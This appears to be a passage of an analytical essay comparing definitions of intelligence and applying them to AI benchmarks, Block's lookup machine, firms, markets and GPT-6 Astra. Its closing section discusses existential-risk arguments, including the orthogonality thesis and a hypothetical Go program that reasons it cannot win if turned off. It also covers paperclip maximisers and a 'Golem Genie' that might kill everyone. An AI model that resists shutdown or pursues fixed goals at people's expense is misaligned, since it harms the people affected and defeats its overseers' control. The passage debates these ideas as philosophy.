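Ilić and Gignac suggest that their common factor reflects achievement rather than intelligence. Psychologists make the same distinction between a history exam, which tests what a student has learned, and a puzzle that is new to everyone. Larger models scored higher on the factor, though the gains shrank as size increased. Chollet's objection to measuring skill applies to this factor too, because a model with more capacity can absorb more of its training text, so its scores in law, medicine and arithmetic could all rise together without any improvement in how it handles something new.

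Krakauer thinks the common factor may be weakening. It explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released after that, when companies began to sell models trained to reason at length. The last group has only four models, though, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor.

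Krakauer also sees specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one, because most of the correlations between five benchmarks are negative once the main factor is removed, with an average of −0.24. That average is weak evidence because the five benchmarks have nearly equal loadings, so what is left of a model's scores has to add up to roughly zero. Any five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The better evidence of specialisation is that two pairs of benchmarks remain clearly positively correlated: difficult mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

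The newest models show some specialisation too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, which serves a similar purpose to a *g* score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The single score therefore summarises fairly how both models compare with older ones, but it doesn't help a programmer much in choosing between them.

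### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses the CHC model to divide cognition into ten abilities, adapts tests from human psychology for each, and gives every ability 10% of the total score. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped to develop the model, is one of the paper's 33 authors.

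| | Examples of what the tests require | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing science, history and everyday facts | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out a rule, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list, following a long video | 2 | 4 |
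| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Rotating a shape mentally, solving a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but, like GPT-4, could not store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues also explain how a strength can disguise a weakness. A model that can hold a very long text in working memory may seem to remember a project, but this takes a lot of computation and doesn't work well for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. A search engine can similarly make up for a model's tendency to invent facts.

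The total depends on the weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues call their choice one of many reasonable ones. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would fall from 57% to 51%. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall with nothing for memory storage, and would then have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects to letting strengths compensate for weaknesses, and varies how much compensation to allow. GPT-5 would score zero under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root.

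Aguilera Briones sees an important advantage in taking the structure from an existing theory. Psychologists drew up the list of abilities before the argument about AGI began, so developers can't drop the ones their system lacks. But while the definition requires a broad range of abilities, it doesn't require a system to transfer what it knows to new conditions. It also leaves out the ability to act independently, and doesn't make clear whether a system that performs only when prompted could qualify.

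Another problem with borrowing the human list is that factor analysis finds abilities by looking at how people differ, so it can't find one that all people have to the same degree. Almost every adult knows that a cup still exists when someone puts it in a cupboard, so an IQ test for adults has no reason to check for this knowledge. A machine might lack something equally basic, and testers who relied on the human list might not think to test for it.

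Hendrycks and colleagues list no scores for models after GPT-5 on their website. Newer models would probably do better on reasoning, which includes ARC-type puzzles, but that is little evidence of better memory storage. In ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*, co-author Adam Khoja gives a 50% chance that some model will reach 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The team expected ordinary research to fill most of the gaps, but thought continual learning would require a breakthrough.

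### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Legg, proposes a similar profile with a stricter procedure. Its list also has ten items, but draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as mental testing. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic faculties.

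Under this proposal, testers give the AI system a broad set of private tasks that an independent group has checked. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the human median on nine faculties and below it on one would still count as having a significant weakness. Burnell and colleagues predict that such a system will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Researchers can test this prediction to check whether the ten faculties are the right ones.

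So far this is only a plan. The profiles in the report are of imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to create some of the missing tests.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They admit that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Testing the whole system is sensible for predicting what a product will do, since nobody will use the model without its tools. But it makes AI testing less like human testing, in which psychologists don't allow calculators.

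### Profiles and results

The main advantage of these definitions over Yudkowsky's, efficient cross-domain optimisation, is that people can use them now. An engineer who reads that GPT-5 scored 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage knows to work on memory storage. Nobody can calculate a score under Yudkowsky's definition, and there is no agreed list of domains to divide one between.

But a percentile can't go above 100. A machine slightly better than every person in the sample would get the same profile from Burnell and colleagues as one a million times better. The AGI Score also stops at the level of a highly proficient adult. Yudkowsky's definition has no such ceiling, which matters to anyone reasoning about machines far beyond people. His definition also accounts for the resources a system uses. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed but not cost, and Burnell and colleagues recommend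 measuring response speed separately because it depends partly on the hardware.

Strong separate abilities don't always produce good results, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index. Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive tests can help explain why a system fails but can't replace trying it on the actual job. They also say that a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, need separate tests.

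A low score can also understate what a machine can do. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from AI that can engineer a pandemic or carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids, and note that some of these systems could arrive before AGI. A machine could be deaf, forget every conversation and get perhaps half marks when measured against a well-educated adult, and still be able to do either.

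## Cases on which the definitions disagree

When a definition of intelligence gives a surprising result, either the definition or people's intuition could be wrong. Zoologists rejected the common belief that whales were fish, and their concept of a fish was better for it. So when a definition sounds odd in a particular case, we still have to ask whether the oddness is a good reason to change it.

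### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation about anything without working anything out. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is vast but finite. A huge team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

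Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any cleverness in its replies comes from its programmers. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. Jones seems brilliant because the grandmasters are really playing each other.

Block was attacking the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, but his machine is a problem for any definition based purely on outward performance. If a psychologist types out a verbal IQ test, the machine gets Aunt Bertha's score, or a genius's if the programmers imitated a genius. It also does well on Yudkowsky's formula for optimisation power. If one sentence in a million would be a sensible reply and the machine replies 50 times in an hour, random sentences would do as well with a probability of 1 in 10<sup>300</sup>,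 so the machine scores nearly 1,000 bits. Its universal intelligence is low, because it can only talk, but a large enough table of actions can score almost as high as AIXI. Block argues that programmers could in principle extend his table to everything a robot sees and does.

An obvious answer is to count memory among the resources the machine uses. Block estimates, rather arbitrarily, that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words, which gives 10<sup>1,500</sup> strings of 100 sentences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that an intelligent system must also avoid this kind of exponential growth. Block replied that this concedes his main point, because it judges a system partly by how it produces its answers. He added that human brains may only postpone exponential growth for long enough to be useful, and that a version of his machine might do the same.

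Yudkowsky can make this concession without changing his definition, which included efficiency from the start. But whether the machine is intelligent then depends on which resources an observer counts. If the programmers arrange the conversations as a branching tree, the machine only has to follow one branch at each turn, so it is fast and does very little processing, though it needs an enormous memory. Block imagines a universe in which matter is infinitely divisible and the whole table of conversations fits inside a head. If storing the table took almost no resources there, the machine would be highly efficient.

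Observers could instead count the programmers' work against the machine, but a table might also arise by chance. Block says in a footnote that a machine produced this way would be just as unintelligent. Chollet's formula handles this case better because it counts what a system knows at the start, wherever the knowledge came from. The machine starts with the complete solution, which leaves nothing to generalise, so it scores zero. But a pocket calculator also scores zero at arithmetic, so the formula doesn't capture the difference most people see between working out an answer and looking it up.

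Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, tries to measure this difference. Choi defines a system's intelligence density as

log₂ *N* / *C*,

where *N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and *C* is the length of its complete description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help anyone predict the other.

Choi's main example is multiplication. A table of one-digit products has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits, so its density is about 0.009. A table for two-digit numbers has 10,000 entries, and even at 7 bits each its density is only 0.0002. The method children learn at school needs the small table and about 100 bits of rules, or 800 bits in all. Its density is 0.017 for two-digit numbers and 0.83 for 100-digit numbers, and keeps rising as the numbers get longer. Choi says a system memorises if its description has to grow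 with the number of outputs, and knows if a fixed description covers more and more of them. For conversations of 100 words, Block's machine has a density of about 10<sup>−400</sup>.

Choi's density formula separates stored answers from knowledge that extends to new cases, and the result doesn't depend on the price of memory or on who filled the table. But density is a poor measure of intelligence. A program that repeats whatever anyone types has a very short description and outputs as varied as its inputs, so by the formula it knows its domain and has a far higher density than a human brain. Choi accepts that specialised systems have high densities and general ones low densities, and treats the correctness of the outputs as a separate question.

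Block's argument requires only that his machine be logically possible. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) considers whether the laws of nature would allow one, and uses the age of the universe to estimate the longest Turing test it could pass. A blog post by the same author, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), calls memorisation the best argument against such tests. If no real machine could get through a long conversation by memorisation, a good performance is still evidence that a machine does more than look up stored replies. Block's case shows that performance alone can't define intelligence, but it is a much weaker objection to using performance as evidence of intelligence.

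Block also describes a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in someone's body and makes a robot do whatever that person would do. He thinks this robot is arguably unintelligent too. This claim is much less convincing, because the robot could learn a language or find a new proof whenever the person could. If a definition counts the robot as intelligent, we should give up the intuition that it isn't.

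### Systems that want nothing

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, and later train it to follow instructions and connect it to tools. At the first stage, the model doesn't seem to have any goals. If its prompt contains the opening of a chess game, it tends to continue with the moves those players would be likely to make, which are strong for grandmasters and weak for beginners.

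Yudkowsky's formula requires a preference ordering. An observer could supply one by saying that the model prefers accurate predictions, but a model can meet that standard without wanting to. Suppose a program publishes share-price forecasts that investors react to. If the program wanted to be right, it would have a reason to publish an alarming forecast that caused the fall it predicted. A program that only works out what past data suggest has no such reason. Yudkowsky wanted to make it possible to recognise intelligence without assuming that a system wants anything, but in this case his formula requires that assumption.

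Researchers could get round the problem by testing what the predictor could achieve as part of an agent. They could add a program that uses the predictor to estimate the results of several actions and then takes the action with the best result. However, the score would measure the whole system, so a better method of choosing actions would raise it without any change to the predictor.

The other three definitions don't require the model to have preferences, but they can underestimate the model's intelligence. If a prompt shows an exam paper full of mistakes, the most likely continuation contains more mistakes, even if the model could have produced the right answers. The model would then score low on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter's measure has a similar problem, because a model that continues a record of poor play will earn little reward. In Chollet's tests, the examples in the prompt usually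 show what a good answer looks like, but his formula gives a trained model credit only for what it learns from those examples.

Wang's alternative definition of intelligence, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, requires no fixed utility function. It describes a system with limited capacity that has to respond in real time, may face tasks its designers never thought of, and uses its experience to cope as well as it can. A weather program that keeps learning from its errors could qualify to some extent. A language model that has finished training adapts only to the text it is given, so it qualifies to a lesser extent than its knowledge might suggest. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence but doesn't qualify at all, because it has unlimited computing power.

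That verdict on AIXI is reasonable if the aim is to explain how real minds cope with their limits. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know what a machine could do, because a finished system might be extremely capable without adapting any further. Wang's definition also still relies partly on goals, because adapting means coping better, and the system's tasks determine what counts as better.

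We can measure how well a system predicts without assuming that it has preferences. A uniform random guess over a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 50,000, which corresponds to 15.6 bits of surprise. If a model gives that word a probability of 1/4, the surprise is only 2 bits, or 13.6 fewer. The average reduction over a long text shows how well the model predicts. This measure suits a base language model much better than one based on how well outcomes satisfy the model's preferences.

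A system could predict the result of every possible action perfectly and still have no basis for choosing one. Chen therefore adds the ability to benefit from predictions, which he calls gainability. This brings preferences back, because a benefit has to be good for someone. The language model gains nothing from being right. If a benefit to its users is enough, a printed tide table also qualifies, since it predicts accurately and sailors benefit from it. Choi avoids this problem by measuring the computing ability that makes achieving goals possible, whether or not the system has goals.

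Most people would say that a model has some intelligence if it can complete a difficult proof it has never seen, even if it has no goals. This counts against efficient cross-domain optimisation as a general definition. It matters less for Yudkowsky's purpose, since he mainly wanted to reason about systems that steer events.

### Firms and markets

A firm receives information from its surroundings and acts on them, so it meets the usual definition of an agent. The staff of a car maker can design engines, fight lawsuits and run advertising campaigns, which none of them could do alone. By Yudkowsky's definition, the firm seems to be a powerful optimiser across many domains, though measuring its efficiency requires counting everyone's time.

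The firm's preferences are harder to identify. Suppose three owners with equal votes can expand the business, pay themselves a dividend or sell up. Maya ranks the options in that order. Tom prefers the dividend, then selling, then expanding. Ruth prefers selling, then expanding, then the dividend. Maya and Ruth outvote Tom to choose expansion over the dividend, Maya and Tom choose the dividend over selling, and Tom and Ruth choose selling over expansion. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so they don't provide the ranking from worst to best that Yudkowsky's formula needs.

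Real firms usually avoid such circles by putting someone in charge. If assuming that a firm seeks profit helps an observer predict its decisions, it makes sense to treat profit as the firm's preference. But if its managers care more about their own pay and status, the firm will look like a poor optimiser of profit, even if the managers are very good at getting what they want.

Nobody is in charge of a market, but when a flood closes a road, prices change and suppliers find other routes, so an observer can predict that food will reach the shops without knowing how. In this way a market resembles the friend driving to the airport. But prices give more weight to people with more money. If one loaf is left, a rich man who offers $20 for it to feed his ducks will get it ahead of a poor woman who needs it for dinner but can offer only $2. An observer can describe the market as maximising what people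 are willing to pay, although hardly anyone in it has that aim.

Legg and Hutter's formula applies to a firm if its staff agree on which button to press and someone cares about the reward. A market is easier to judge as a predictor than as an agent. It has no way to press a button, but when people bet on an election, the prices imply a probability for each candidate, which researchers can compare with the result.

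If a firm takes an IQ test, it can let its best puzzle-solver answer every question, so the score is weak evidence of the firm's own intelligence. Psychologists have tried tests that require people to work together. Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in 2010 that small groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, as is true of individuals. Nobody has a comparable set of tests and norms for whole companies.

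Chollet's definition also has a gap when applied to firms. A firm that hires a translator can acquire French in a day with no practice. Its learning efficiency is enormous unless the translator's years of study count as the firm's experience. They probably should count, but then the score depends on where the observer draws the firm's boundary and when the measurement starts.

It seems reasonable to call a firm intelligent if its members act together towards a fairly stable goal. People more often call firms well run than intelligent, but that is weak evidence against using the word, because they rarely need to compare firms with animals or machines. It is clearer to say what a market does well than to insist that it is one agent.

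### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good test of the definitions because researchers have measured it in several ways, with uneven results. It did better than the best human experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's AI research problems. Yet on the ARC-AGI-3 games, it scored 99.9% when it kept its earlier reasoning and 62.7% when it kept only its own notes.

Astra is highly intelligent by Yudkowsky's definition because it gets good results in many domains and, in AI research, gets them with less computing time than experts. But this doesn't show that it ranks above a skilled person overall. Even the later GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. If an employee meets that standard but can't match Astra at AI research, the definition doesn't rank the two until someone decides how much each domain matters.

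Nobody can calculate Astra's universal intelligence, but the formula suggests which of its abilities would matter. If a research problem takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a game, it counts for 2<sup>1,000</sup> times less, so success at research would barely change the total. Even the games would count for little compared with far simpler environments, such as one that rewards an agent for alternating between two buttons. Astra would probably do well in those, but so would much weaker programs. Legg and Hutter's measure might therefore give Astra a high score that hardly reflects what makes it unusual.

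By psychometric definitions, Astra has a high average ability but an uneven profile. It led Epoch's capabilities index, so it is the most intelligent model on that list if the index is treated as a measure of *g*. But it came behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, so an employer would learn less about Astra from its index score than about a person from an IQ score.

Astra comes closest to a clearly favourable assessment under Chollet's definition, because it learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. But nobody knows how much its training helps with such games, so its learning efficiency could still be well below a person's.

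The four definitions disagree on how intelligent Astra is, but it would be a mistake to reject them all for that reason. The intuition that there must be a single ranking of Astra and a human expert should be dropped first. People expect a single ranking because human abilities tend to be correlated, and Astra's are less reliably so.

### The charge that the definition assumes dangerous goals

MIRI adopted Yudkowsky's definition while arguing that advanced AI could be dangerous, which raises the suspicion that the definition assumes part of the conclusion. Someone may accept that AI is becoming more intelligent, meaning that it answers more questions correctly. If "intelligence" is then taken to mean the power to steer the world towards one's preferences, that person seems to have agreed, without any evidence about goals, that AI is acquiring goals and getting better at pursuing them.

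Muehlhauser and Helm's "optimization power" includes the ability to achieve goals about the state of the world, which they think Legg's formula leaves out. They have in mind a future machine whose utility function covers states of the world, rather than the reinforcement learners of their day, which only sought reward. They use this definition to argue that a machine with great optimisation power will be very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are, and that people would find it difficult to specify safe goals.

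Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate the danger with a "Golem Genie", which has immense power and enforces any moral theory exactly as stated. If told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat a single pleasant experience, and if told to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. These disasters require a machine with goals about the whole world, which is how Muehlhauser and Helm describe it from the beginning.

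In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from AI from two premises, and argue that each is true only in a different sense of "intelligence". The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think such a machine would need general intelligence like ours, only more of it. The second is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. They think this thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal.

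A chess program has instrumental intelligence, but it knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's weaknesses. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine able to do this should also be able to ask whether winning at chess is worth it. They imagine a greatly improved Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", and they see no good reason for that limit.

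The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go program could consider any thought that people can, but it wouldn't have to accept it. If its only goal is to win, and "negative utility" means fewer wins, it will correctly reject the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, as long as the killing doesn't change the number of wins.

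Häggström applies the same reasoning to a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will judge the new goal by how many paperclips would result, and will usually keep the one it has. He allows for exceptions, such as when a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first one takes up conservation, and offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The first machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. Häggström also considers whether objective moral truths could change this conclusion, and leaves part of that question unsettled.

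He is convincing on the narrower point that a machine could reflect on its goals without adopting better ones. Müller and Cannon's own example of general intelligence supports him. In it, a general decides to lose a battle in order to win the war. This is instrumental reasoning, because she gives up a lesser goal for a greater one.

Häggström's examples begin with a machine that has one fixed goal. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems matter more, Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, maximising paperclips had never been its real goal. That follows from the way he set up the example, but it doesn't show whether real machines will have such goals. He also says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. A language model that only predicts text can serve people's goals, but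 that doesn't show that it pursues them, since a map also serves people's goals without pursuing them.

Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the definition only names a capacity and leaves open which systems have it. This reply works for conditional claims, such as that people would be in danger if a machine could steer the world far better than they could and had goals incompatible with their survival. Anyone can assess that claim without deciding whether a chess program or a language model has goals. Muehlhauser and Helm's remarks about paperclips are also conditional, since they describe what a machine would do if its goal system aimed at paperclips.

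The reply fails when someone uses evidence about one kind of intelligence to predict another. Higher exam scores or more accurate text prediction don't by themselves show that a model pursues goals. Someone who argues that AI is becoming dangerous has to show separately that developers are building systems that choose actions for their effects, and that these systems may pursue aims that conflict with ours.

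There is now good evidence that developers are building such systems. GPT-6 Astra tries out moves to win games and plans experiments to improve a result. This evidence comes from the system's behaviour, so it would be just as strong under any definition of intelligence. It also answers part of Müller and Cannon's objection, because Astra can deal with both a game and the research that might produce a better player. But Astra's scores don't show that it has a lasting goal of its own, which is different from trying to finish a task that someone has set.

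### The verdicts side by side

| | Efficient cross-domain optimisation | Universal intelligence | Mental tests | Learning efficiency | What should give way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Block's machine** | Low if memory counts, otherwise high | Low if it only talks; a bigger table could score near the top | Whatever score its programmers chose | Zero | Definitions based on performance alone |
| **Language model that only predicts** | Unclear without preferences | Probably too low | Possibly too low | Counts only what it learns from the prompt | The requirement of preferences |
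| **Firm** | High if its preferences are consistent | Testable if its staff act together | Perhaps its best puzzle-solver's score | Depends on whether recruits' education counts | The intuition that only individuals can be intelligent |
| **Market** | Depends on whose wants count | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | The idea that it is one agent |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | High, but unranked against many skilled people | Probably high, mostly for simple tasks | High average, uneven profile | Learns games fast; prior knowledge unknown | The intuition that there must be one ranking |
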